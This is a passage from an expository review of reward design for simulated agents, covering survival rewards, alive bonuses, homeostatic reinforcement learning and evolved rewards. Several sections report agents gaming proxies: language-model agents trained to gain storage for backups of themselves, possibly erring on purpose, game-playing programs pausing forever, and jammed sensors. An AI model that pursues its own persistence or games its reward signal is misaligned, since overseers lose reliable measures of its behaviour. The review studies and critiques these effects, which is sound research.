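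The combined reward can favour a family that dies out. Ignoring discounting, a family of 100 copies that live for 50 steps and leave no descendants earns 5,000, counting one reward of 100 per step for the whole family. A family of ten copies that last for 400 steps earns 4,000 on the same count. The longevity reward favours the second family, giving it 400 and the first 50. Rosseau and colleagues plan to compare the three rewards in Neural MMO, a game world in which agents forage and fight, but have not reported any results.

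### Storage space as a measure of survival

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) claim that training an agent through its own survival can make "proxy optimisation impossible". Their agents are language models that write and run code in simulated computer systems to gain storage space. Storage could hold backup copies of an agent and its training data, so Dodgson and colleagues compare it to the food and shelter that keep an animal alive. They argue that any trick that earned a high score without helping the agent persist would use up the resource it depended on, and so would die out.

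In each run, the model explores the system, lists strategies for gaining space and writes code to carry one out. If the code fails, the model sees the error message and gets three attempts to fix the code. A program then measures how much storage the run gained or lost. Runs that gained space become training data, and the rest are discarded. After collecting about 4,500 records, Dodgson and colleagues trained the original model on them, along with 500 unrelated records to preserve its other abilities. The new version then generated the next set of data.

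They repeated this to produce 13 versions in each of three lineages, all starting from the same small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Up to version 5, every lineage trained on all the data it had collected so far. After that, they used different rules. These are the average shares of storage gained in separate tests that did not feed back into training:

| Lineage | Training data after version 5 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Best version | Version 13 |
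|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terese | All earlier data | 3.1% | 12.8% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Miri | The three latest sets | 3.4% | 6.2% | 11.3% | 9.0% |
| Katalin | The three best sets | 4.3% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 5.7% |

Terese's improvement is large and looks genuine. It also carried over to a Windows-based system, where version 13 gained 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the untrained model. Katalin improved until version 10 and then collapsed. Dodgson and colleagues think that training on the highest-scoring sets preserved strategies that worked well in particular situations but lost the ordinary skills needed to combine them.

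The evidence for that explanation is thin. Each rule had only one lineage, and chance alone can produce large differences between lineages. By version 5, Terese was already gaining twice as much as Miri, although all three lineages had followed the same rule until then. Katalin's versions 12 and 13 also trained on the same three sets, so the second poor result is more like a repeat of the first than a further decline. And Dodgson and colleagues describe the measure used to choose Katalin's "best" sets as working code in one place and storage gained in another.

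The models also became less likely to write working code at the first attempt. In the separate tests, Terese's success rate on first attempts rose from 18% to 51% by version 3, then fell to zero by version 13. But over the whole period, the share of its code that ran successfully rose from 26% to 88%. Dodgson and colleagues believe that the models learned to make mistakes on purpose because the error messages gave them useful information.

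A simpler explanation is that the models may have been imitating their own mistakes. If a run gained space, every record from it counted equally in training, including the code that had failed. A run without errors produced three records and a run with errors produced more, so runs with errors took up a larger part of the training data. Terese's version 13 still solved 76% of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, so the models had not lost the ability to write correct code. One could tell the two explanations apart by removing the failed code from the training data and checking whether first attempts improved.

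The experiment does not support the claim that proxy optimisation is impossible. Dodgson and colleagues tell the model in the opening instruction that its goal is to find and free up space for future backups, so storage is a target they chose, much as another designer might choose food. The filter then keeps any run that gains space, whether one megabyte or a thousand. It therefore selects for gaining some space, which is a proxy for gaining a lot of space, which is in turn a proxy for survival.

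The agents' survival also did not depend on the storage they gained. Dodgson and colleagues trained the next version once they had enough records, whether or not there was room for a backup. If an agent made its simulated system unusable, they generated a new one and let the agent continue, whereas a creature that ruined its only habitat would die. Even a run that gained space by deleting the agent's own backups would pass the filter. Measuring what code does is harder to game than asking another model to judge it, but code can still do well on the measurement without serving the aim.

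### Surviving by doing nothing

A survival reward can also work as intended and still produce an agent that does nothing of interest. Researchers who train simulated bodies to walk often add an "alive bonus" for every time step that the body has not fallen over. In one standard task, a humanoid receives 5 points per time step for up to 1,000 time steps, so it can earn almost 5,000 points by standing still.

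Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that the survival bonus led their agents to stand still for the full 1,000 steps. Their method makes small random changes to a controller and moves towards the changes that raise its score. To discover walking, it has to try controllers that fall over early, but these score poorly because they stop collecting the bonus when they fall. Other researchers had treated scores of 2,500 or 5,280 as signs of successful learning, although a motionless figure earns about twice the first score.

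Mania and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the survival bonus during training and putting it back for the final evaluation, where their best controllers scored more than 11,500. Agents trained without a reward for staying upright did much better on the full score than those trained with one.

*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) lists survival bonuses among the design choices that contribute to reinforcement learning's reputation for unpredictable results. One likely source of trouble is the size of the bonus. If it is tiny compared with the reward for moving forward, a figure may learn to throw itself forward and fall, because staying upright earns it little. If it is large, walking adds little to the reward for standing still and risks a fall.

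Standing still counts as a failure only because the designers wanted the figure to walk. If they had only wanted it to survive, standing still would have been fine, because the figure never gets hungry and nothing attacks it. Yoshida's creature can't survive by standing still, because its battery drains wherever it is. With a survival objective, as with a food reward, a designer who wants varied behaviour has to build a world that requires it.

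Some agents can also avoid danger by pausing the simulation. A program from 2013 played old Nintendo games by searching for button presses that increased certain numbers in the game's memory. It chose those numbers based on how a person played. It never completed a line in Tetris, but just before the last piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames while it searched for a way out, then resumed and killed three monsters. The program had no explicit survival reward, but an alive bonus that kept accumulating during a pause would encourage the same behavior. A designer can prevent this by counting only the steps on which the game advances.

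## The case for rewarding bodily balance

A designer can reward an agent for bringing its body back to a healthy state, which avoids both the crudeness of a food reward and the delay of a survival reward. The agent gets a signal at every step as its energy rises or falls, and a meal earns more reward when the agent is hungry. Researchers call this approach homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process by which living things keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

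### Reward as a fall in drive

The standard version comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They give each internal variable hᵢ a set point hᵢ*, its ideal level, and define the animal's drive as the distance of its whole internal state H from the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The modeller chooses the constants n and m. The reward at each step is the fall in drive:

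rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

The patch world has one internal variable, energy. With a set point of 60, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from 60. These are the rewards for the same 20-unit meal at three energy levels, ignoring the unit that the creature uses during the step:

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 400 | 0 | +400 |
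| 50 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 60 | 80 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

A plain food reward would be 1 in all three cases. The homeostatic reward also penalizes the creature for each unit it loses, and the penalty grows as it gets hungrier. The penalty is 21 for falling from 50 units to 49 and 101 for falling from 10 to 9.

### Why these rewards keep the body in balance

Keramati and Gutkin proved that a creature that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises its discounted future deviations. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t, the sum of rewards is

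(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The creature cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. The total reward is therefore highest when the second bracket, the discounted sum of future deviations, is lowest. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for an endless life if the drive has an upper limit.

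Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards over a life that ends at step T sum to D₀ − D_T, because the drives in between cancel. A creature that falls from 60 units to 5 and then recovers to 60 gets a total of 0, the same as one that stayed at 60 throughout. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this follows only if reward is a change in drive. A designer who subtracted the drive itself at every step could count all deviations in a life of fixed length without discounting. The advantage of rewarding the change is that the creature gets credit for a meal as soon as it eats. In reward-shaping terms, the reward combines a potential of −D with a small penalty for remaining out of balance.

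Minimising discounted deviations also doesn't guarantee survival. Suppose a creature with 60 units can either stay there or fill up to 100 before a famine of 80 steps. If it stays at 60 it will starve, but filling up takes it 40 units above its set point. A dead creature is assumed to remain at a drive of 3,600, the value for an empty battery. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted deviations total about 245,000 for staying at 60 and less than 40,000 for filling up, so the creature fills up. With a discount factor of 0.9, they total about 1,900 for staying and 9,900 for filling up, so it stays at 60 and dies.

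### Dangers that do not affect the variables

Treating death as an empty battery was an extra assumption. If the rewards stop when the creature dies, it gets the same total as if it had stayed at its last energy level forever. Dying with exactly 60 units would then give it the highest possible total, because it would never deviate again.

The danger in the rich patch has nothing to do with energy. In either patch, a creature can keep its energy between 50 and 70 by eating once every 20 steps. The homeostatic reward therefore gives it almost no reason to choose the safe patch, even though it would live far longer there. Giving death a drive of 3,600 fixes this, because a creature with 60 units would then lose an expected 36 points for each step in the rich patch.

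ForageWorld, the large foraging world described earlier, avoids the problem in two ways. Its reward includes health, and an agent dies when its health reaches zero. It also rewards the level of each variable rather than the change, so an agent in good condition receives a steady reward that it loses if it dies.

### What agents learn from balance

Agents trained in ForageWorld ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29 steps and slept for 26% of the time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the reward for keeping four bodily variables above half correlates strongly with survival time. The reward is fairly lenient, since an agent with two of the four below half still earns 0.1 per step. An agent cannot keep all four above half all the time, because it can sleep only when its energy is below half.

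An agent can learn to move around as a by-product of keeping its body in balance. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes simulations by Yoshida and colleagues in which the reward depended only on the agents' internal states, but the agents still learned to move their whole bodies because they needed to reach food.

A homeostatic agent can also learn to leave its set point on purpose. When researchers gave rats a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the rats cooled less and less over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that could respond to the signal by warming up. Warming up early moved them away from the set point for a while but reduced their total deviation once the alcohol took effect.

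Another of their simulations addressed the problem that a creature cannot learn from a mistake that kills it. An agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. It knew nothing at first, but each move in the wrong direction brought an immediate penalty, and in a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the furthest any went was 61 units, so some would have died if going beyond 50 had been fatal. The agents could also reverse any step, which a starving creature with no food nearby cannot do.

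Agents can find it hard to learn from a reward for bodily balance. The strongest evidence is the benchmark by Pihlakas and Pyykkö, in which trained agents did no better than chance once overeating was penalised, although Yoshida's creature learned a similar task on a smaller grid. The theorem about balance describes the best possible behaviour but does not guarantee that an agent will find it.

### Helping a partner

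A homeostatic agent has no reason to care about another agent's body. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested what would make such an agent help another. They based their first simulated world on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner cannot reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and it stays low until it eats. At every step the possessor either eats or passes food to its partner. The episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

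Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could see its partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted towards its own. In the coupled versions, the possessor's drive was

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner.

An agent's drive was about 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.0 when it was low, so a fall in the partner's energy cost a coupled possessor about 1.5. They trained 20 agents in each condition:

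| Sees partner's energy | Drives coupled | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was low |

Both agents stayed alive for long periods only when their drives were coupled. Without coupling, agents with food let their partners starve even when they could see the partners' need, and training did not lengthen the episodes.

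The same pattern appeared in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-square corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In the other world, both agents moved freely on a field, but an agent with very little energy could not move, and rare accidents could put either agent in that state. In one example, a coupled agent collected food and brought it to its immobilised partner, which could then move again.

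The uncoupled possessors were so indifferent partly because their rewards came only from changes in their own drive. When the partner died, the episode ended for both agents, but a possessor with high energy lost no reward. A reward of 1 for each living step would have given it a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. The experiment therefore shows only that these self-interested agents had nothing to gain from helping, not that such agents never help.

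Coupling also puts the partner's need directly into the reward, so it would be an exaggeration to say that concern for others emerged by itself. The agents still had to learn how to meet that need, which in the corridor meant fetching, carrying and passing in sequence.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), the possessor could no longer observe its partner's energy directly. A fixed network turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The possessor learned to estimate its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same method to its partner. It learned to help as its estimates improved. This works because both agents express the same condition in the same way, so the possessor might misread an agent with a different kind of body.

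### The rats that sought salt

The value of food may depend on the state of the body. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested how 12 rats would respond to a need they had never had before. A metal lever appeared in the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

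Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found the strong salt water disgusting. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels returned to normal, the attraction partly disappeared, even though they had not tasted the solution again.

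An animal that learned the value of the lever only from past rewards would have kept avoiding it until it had tasted salt in its new condition. Rewarding balance does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose a patch-world creature has always had at least 60 units of energy, so every full meal has brought a penalty of 400 or more. If it has stored a single value for food, it will avoid food the first time its energy drops to 40. But if it has learned that a meal adds 20 units, it can calculate that the meal would now bring a reward of 400. Keramati and Gutkin describe an agent of this second kind, which predicts what an action will add to its body and works out the reward from its current needs.

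Steven Byrnes made a similar distinction in a LessWrong post about the rats, though he has since marked the post as outdated. He argued that the result rules out learning about reward only by receiving it, but that an agent could behave like the rats if it could use its true reward function to evaluate outcomes it had only imagined. He doubted that brains can do this and suggested instead that an innate circuit rewards an animal for thinking of salt when its body lacks salt.

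Robinson and Berridge favour a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). It adds log κ to the reward an animal has learned to expect from a cue, where κ is 1 in the animal's usual state and rises with need. A κ of 20, for example, raises a learned value of −2 to +1. The lever that predicted nothing did not become attractive, so the increase must apply only to cues for salt, which means the animal must still know what each lever predicts. Keramati and Gutkin object that a model of this kind cannot explain why rats warmed up before an injection of alcohol, since their temperature was still normal when they got the cue.

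The salt result also has a limit. In earlier experiments, rats that had to perform an action to get salt did not do so until they had tasted it while salt-deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive object in front of them that they associated with the taste.

### When needs conflict

A body has several variables, and restoring one can disturb another. The constants n and m in the formula for drive determine how such conflicts are resolved, sometimes in surprising ways. Suppose a creature is 20 units short of energy, and a meal would make up the shortage. If the drive is the sum of the squared distances, the meal is worth 400 however thirsty the creature is. If the drive is the straight-line distance, with n and m both equal to 2, the meal is worth 20 to a creature with enough water but only 3.9 to one that is 50 units short.

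Keramati and Gutkin see this second pattern as an advantage, because severe hunger suppresses other motives in real animals. A designer's choice of how to measure distance therefore also affects how motivated a thirsty creature is to eat.

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, found that an agent does better when its priorities can change from moment to moment. Their agent lives on a six-by-six grid and has to manage hunger, thirst and a need for air that gets worse when it stands on water. When it spreads its attention evenly, it reads each internal signal correctly 65% of the time. When it concentrates on whichever need seems most urgent, it reads that signal correctly 90% of the time and the others 57%.

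The agent survived 41% of its 60-step trials when it concentrated on the most urgent need and 20% when it spread its attention evenly. Concentrating on the least urgent need was worse than either. The agent used active inference, acting to make what it sensed match what its designer had set it to prefer, rather than learning from homeostatic reward. The result still suggests that an agent must have both a good formula for combining its needs and a way to identify the most urgent one.

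### Changing the reading instead of the body

An agent can only be rewarded for bodily changes that are measured. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key when water was delivered to the mouth, but not when the same amount was delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by assuming that the brain estimates the benefit of food and water from taste, long before digestion. This makes the reward fast, but it also allows an artificial sweetener to trigger a reward for calories it doesn't contain.

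They model very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward. With squared drive and meals of 20 units, the bonus is equivalent to raising the set point by T/40. A bonus of 400 would therefore make a patch-world creature behave as if its ideal energy level were 70 rather than 60. In their simulations, agents with access to such food ate more and settled above their true set point.

A creature that could jam its battery sensor at 60 would record no deviation and collect the best possible total while its real battery ran down. In a simulation, the designer can prevent this by calculating the reward from the true battery level and giving the creature no action that alters the calculation, but a robot has to rely on sensors. Keramati and Gutkin point out that animals can correct their estimates by learning what a food later does to the body. This helps only if the creature has a second source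 of information that it has not also corrupted.

### Goals with an upper limit

Under a plain food reward, another meal always adds to the total, whereas under a homeostatic reward the total can never exceed D₀. A creature that starts with 40 units of energy can earn at most 400, whether its world contains ten meals or a million. A 20-unit meal earns the full 400 at once, a 40-unit meal earns nothing, and a 60-unit meal gives −1,200. This removes the simplest reason for an agent to behave like the paperclip maximiser.

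This limit applies only to the creature's body, not to the measures it might take to protect it. If there is any chance of famine, a store of a thousand meals may be slightly safer than a store of ten, and a creature with nothing else to do could keep collecting. But each additional meal reduces the risk by less than the one before, so even a small penalty for effort would eventually outweigh the benefit of storing more. A designer can supply that penalty by including fatigue among the variables. A fixed penalty would not stop an agent with a plain food reward if the reward for each meal exceeded the penalty for getting it.

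### Who chooses the set points

A designer still has to choose the agent's set point, such as an energy level of 60. Critics of set points in biology argue that a stable body weight, for instance, may just be where opposing processes settle. Keramati and Gutkin reply that any system that settles in this way can also be described as having a set point and a drive. This defends their mathematics but doesn't help a designer choose the number.

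They also propose that drive is high in states where a species is rarely found. A designer could use that to estimate set points from data, although a common state isn't necessarily safe. Yoshida's survival curve offers a more direct method, since the set point can be the level at which creatures are least likely to die.

Some motives have no obvious set point. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory does not yet cover social rewards or the appeal of novelty. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) suggest that curiosity could develop from homeostasis alone in agents with memory, because exploring helps them stay alive, but they have not tested the idea. Parents that sacrifice themselves for their young are harder to explain, because they give up their own balance. Keramati and Gutkin say that stability may be only a means to reproduction,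 and they treat the set points and the shape of the drive as quantities that evolution has tuned.

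## The case for letting survival select the rewards

Keramati and Gutkin leave the tuning of set points to evolution, and a designer of simulated creatures can do the same with rewards. The designer decides only which lives count as successful, and an outer search, as in Singh and colleagues' nested searches, finds how much a meal or a step into danger should be worth. The creatures still learn from quick, simple rewards, so they avoid the long delays of a survival reward, and nobody has to guess the right values.

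The reward that the search finds depends on how the designer measures success. Suppose every patch-world creature is born with a reward of 1 for each meal and a penalty of x for each step in the rich patch. The penalty works like an inborn fear. With a discount factor of 0.99, a life in the safe patch is worth about 10 and a life in the rich patch about 50(1 − x), so a creature learns to stay in the safe patch only if x is above about 0.8. If the designer counts how many creatures are alive after 1,000 steps, the search will settle on a strong fear. If creatures instead split in two after every fifty meals, as in the first section, the fearless ones take over because they leave more living descendants.

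### A definition of the best reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this two-level idea a formal definition. It starts with a particular learning agent, the set R of reward functions that the agent could use, a range of environments it might be born into, and a fitness function F. For each reward function r in R, the agent learns in a randomly drawn environment for a whole lifetime. This produces a history h, and F gives the history a score. The optimal reward function is

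r* = the r in R with the highest expected F(h),

where the expectation averages over the environments and over luck within each life. F could, for example, count meals, offspring or steps survived.

The set R includes the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for whatever raises its fitness. The optimal reward function can therefore never do worse than the fitness-based one, as Singh and colleagues point out in their longer paper. This follows from the definition alone, so only experiments can show whether the difference is ever large. The difference should shrink as the learner improves. With unlimited time, a stable world and a suitable algorithm, an agent would eventually learn the fittest behaviour from the fitness-based reward, although it might do poorly for much of its life before then.

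### A reward for drinking

Singh and colleagues first tested the definition on an agent that lives on a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water. These corners stay the same throughout a life but differ between lives. Eating ends hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

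Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The reward could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, and Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. These values did best:

| Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

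A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 at each step if it was also thirsty. The difference between the two values for a fed agent matters little, because agents were fed on so few steps. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped, and a penalty of 0.04 helped most. Agents that learned from the best reward moved back and forth between food and water.

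Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but these agents ate too little. A rough calculation suggests that a large thirst penalty makes drinking worth too much relative to eating. A drink brings about ten steps of relief, so at a penalty of 0.04 per step it is worth 0.4 in total, while a meal raises the reward for one step by 0.51. At a penalty of 0.4, a drink would be worth 4, or about eight meals, and an agent could earn a high reward by staying beside the water.

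The most obvious reward, a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because it has no negative values. The agents' estimates of future reward start close to zero, so if hunger carries a small penalty, any action an agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, and the agent explores. A reward of 0 doesn't prompt this exploration.

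The agents in this experiment cannot die. Thirst stops them from eating, but every life lasts 75,000 steps. The result shows that a criterion based on food can select a taste for water. The same method would work with survival as the criterion, but Singh and colleagues did not test that.

### Learning to open empty boxes

In a second experiment, the grid held two boxes in random corners. Once the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food inside before the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first half could directly raise its fitness.

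The best of about 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which amounts to a small reward for opening boxes. Agents with this reward spent the foodless half of their lives learning where the boxes were and how to open them, so when food appeared, they immediately collected it at close to their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning when the food appeared.

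Once they had food, agents with the fitness-based reward mostly loitered beside one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average. Agents with the best reward ran between the two boxes, which usually took less time. As with water, some reward functions encouraged this behavior too strongly, and agents kept both boxes open even more often but did not stop to eat.

A potential-based reward, which Ng and colleagues proved leaves the best policy unchanged, would probably not have worked here, because a bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food. Singh and colleagues cite a proof that adding a potential-based reward is equivalent to starting the agent with different estimates, and experience gradually erases the effect of those estimates.

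This experiment also suggests why novelty is appealing, which homeostatic theories have not explained. Hungry rats sometimes prefer exploring to eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach a new space. Singh and colleagues argue that evolution made exploration and play rewarding in themselves, as it did food, because they helped ancestors reproduce. On their account, curiosity and hunger differ only in how directly they lead to reproductive success.

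### When paying for food does worse than chance

The largest gap between the best reward and the fitness-based one came from an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which the agent had a faulty picture of its world. The agent, a bird, lives on a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor.

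The bird learns a model of the world and plans with it at every step, but the model predicts only from what the bird senses now. It has no record of which corridors the bird has just checked, so it predicts food wherever the bird has eaten before. When the only reward was 1 for eating, the bird usually got stuck.

In lives of 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate an average of 1.1 worms. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds with the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward was 0.147 for eating plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. The second term makes up for the missing memory by leading the bird to places it has not visited recently.

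A better planner with a memory would not need this bonus. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as on the world, and a designer who upgrades the learner may have to search again. Singh and colleagues also helped the search by choosing time since the last visit as an ingredient, because they expected it to be useful. The search set only its weight.

### Rewards that evolved through birth and death

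All these searches scored agents centrally by comparing their completed lives. Researchers had combined learning with evolution much earlier. According to Singh and colleagues, Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards in 1991. An animal normally acquires such rewards by learning what predicts food and other primary rewards.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates evolution without an explicit fitness score. Its round creatures move about a walled arena, gaining energy by touching food and losing it by living and moving. A creature is more likely to die if it is old or low on energy, and more likely to reproduce if it has plenty of energy. Each child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function, but starts with a random neural network, so it inherits no skills.

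The reward function has only two parts that can evolve:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_move × force of movement.

Both weights started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10. Kanagawa and Doya ran each simulation for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, in five kinds of arena:

| Arena | Average lifetime in steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | Mostly above 4 | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
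| Larger, with sparser food | 5,718 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than standard |
| Smaller, with denser food | 120,668 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear pattern |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Food cluster that moves around | 6,794 | Similar to standard | Mostly negative in all five runs |

A taste for food therefore evolved from the rules of birth and death alone, provided food was hard enough to get. The positive movement weights are more surprising, because movement uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that they help newborns, which must move to discover food. This is plausible because each creature updated its network only once every 1,024 steps, or about six times in an average life in the standard arena. A newborn that sat still for the first few updates would have little time left to learn.

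When Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food, evolution did not reliably give that food a reward with the right sign. Some populations evolved a dislike of a poor food that still gave them a little energy. In most runs with a poisonous food that took energy away, creatures evolved a positive reward for eating it. They survived because they found ordinary food even more rewarding, and the arena could hold three times as much of it. Selection corrects an error in a reward only to the extent that the error reduces survival or reproduction, so a designer cannot assume that every reward in a surviving population is useful.

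A designer who lets survival select the rewards still has to tune the world by hand, making it difficult enough for selection to work but not so difficult that everything dies. In the arenas with long lifetimes, creatures could get food so easily that good and bad rewards did about equally well. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the basic energy creatures used to stay alive by half, three of ten populations died out within about a million steps. Doubling it killed nine of ten, and doubling the energy used for movement killed all ten.

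### Giving up a harmful reward

If rewards can evolve, a population might also be able to repair a reward that has become harmful. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this with creatures called Ents, which eat plants, reproduce and can pick up coins. Coins are useless, but Bailey gave the Ents a reward coefficient of 0.3 for collecting one, the same as for food. With up to 30 new coins every ten seconds of simulated time, the population survived. At 50 or more it always died out, because the Ents spent too much time on coins and too little on eating and reproducing.

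Bailey then gradually raised the supply from 10 coins every 10 seconds to well beyond the fatal level, and varied what the population could change in response. The inherited traits in the table include body size and lifespan.

| What could change | Populations surviving a fast rise | Populations surviving a slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Inherited traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
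| Behaviour, through learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and traits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Behaviour, rewards and traits | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

With learning alone, populations lasted about 60% longer but still died out, because the Ents were still learning to collect the same rewards. When the rewards could change, the coin reward fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, and the surviving Ents picked up only the coins they happened to be near. When body traits could evolve as well, the population died out under the fast rise. Bailey suggests that harmful combinations of traits killed it off before the rewards could adjust.

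Selection did only part of this repair. Each Ent inherits its reward values from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age. If a mother has collected more coin reward than expected, her child gets a slightly higher coin value, and if she has collected less, the child gets a lower one. By itself, this rule would strengthen any habit an Ent had, including bad ones. Selection corrects this because Ents that chase coins have fewer children, so fewer Ents inherit a high coin value.

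Bailey aptly calls the process a majority vote, since all Ents learn a single shared policy. A family with a low coin reward can change its behaviour only by shifting what the whole population learns. None of the experiments let reward values mutate at random, independently of the mother's experience, so they don't show how much selection could have done by itself.

The method also worked for helpful objects. When picking up a coin gave an Ent energy and made it more likely to reproduce, the coin reward rose to its maximum of 1 and the reward for eating dropped from 0.3 to 0.13 or lower. In another experiment, the Ents had never seen coins and started with a coin reward of almost zero. The coin reward stayed near zero when coins were useless and rose to 1 when they were beneficial.

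When coins were poisonous, survival depended on how strong the poison was and how fast the supply grew. Nine of 12 populations survived a weak poison that increased slowly, and none of 12 survived a strong one that increased quickly.

The patch world shows why speed matters. Suppose it contains 1,000 creatures, of which 990 are fearless and live in the rich patch, and the danger there rises from 1% to 5% per step. A fearless creature that learns about the change will still stay, because at a discount factor of 0.99 the rich patch is worth about 17 meals and the safe patch only 10. If creatures split after every fifty meals, the fearless group shrinks to about 23 after 100 steps and has probably vanished after 200. The ten fearful creatures survive in the safe patch and double every 500 steps, so the population needs about 3,300 steps to recover. Had there been no fearful creatures when the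 danger rose, a fearful mutant would have had to appear within those 200 steps for the population to survive.

### Evolution with no reward at all

A designer could also drop rewards and let selection shape behaviour directly. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated creatures that inherit a complete neural network from their parent, with small random changes, and learn nothing during their lives. They need water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. The largest worlds had more than a million squares and populations of over 60,000.

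In a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other, creatures that wandered inland often failed to find their way back and died of thirst. Their bodies left biomass on the beach, so the sea gradually lost the biomass that new creatures needed. In one run, this killed the whole population after about 185,000 steps. In a similar run, creatures with a sense of direction evolved to walk inland, collect the biomass and return to the water. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining and count it as present when the biomass on land falls by at least 10% from its peak.

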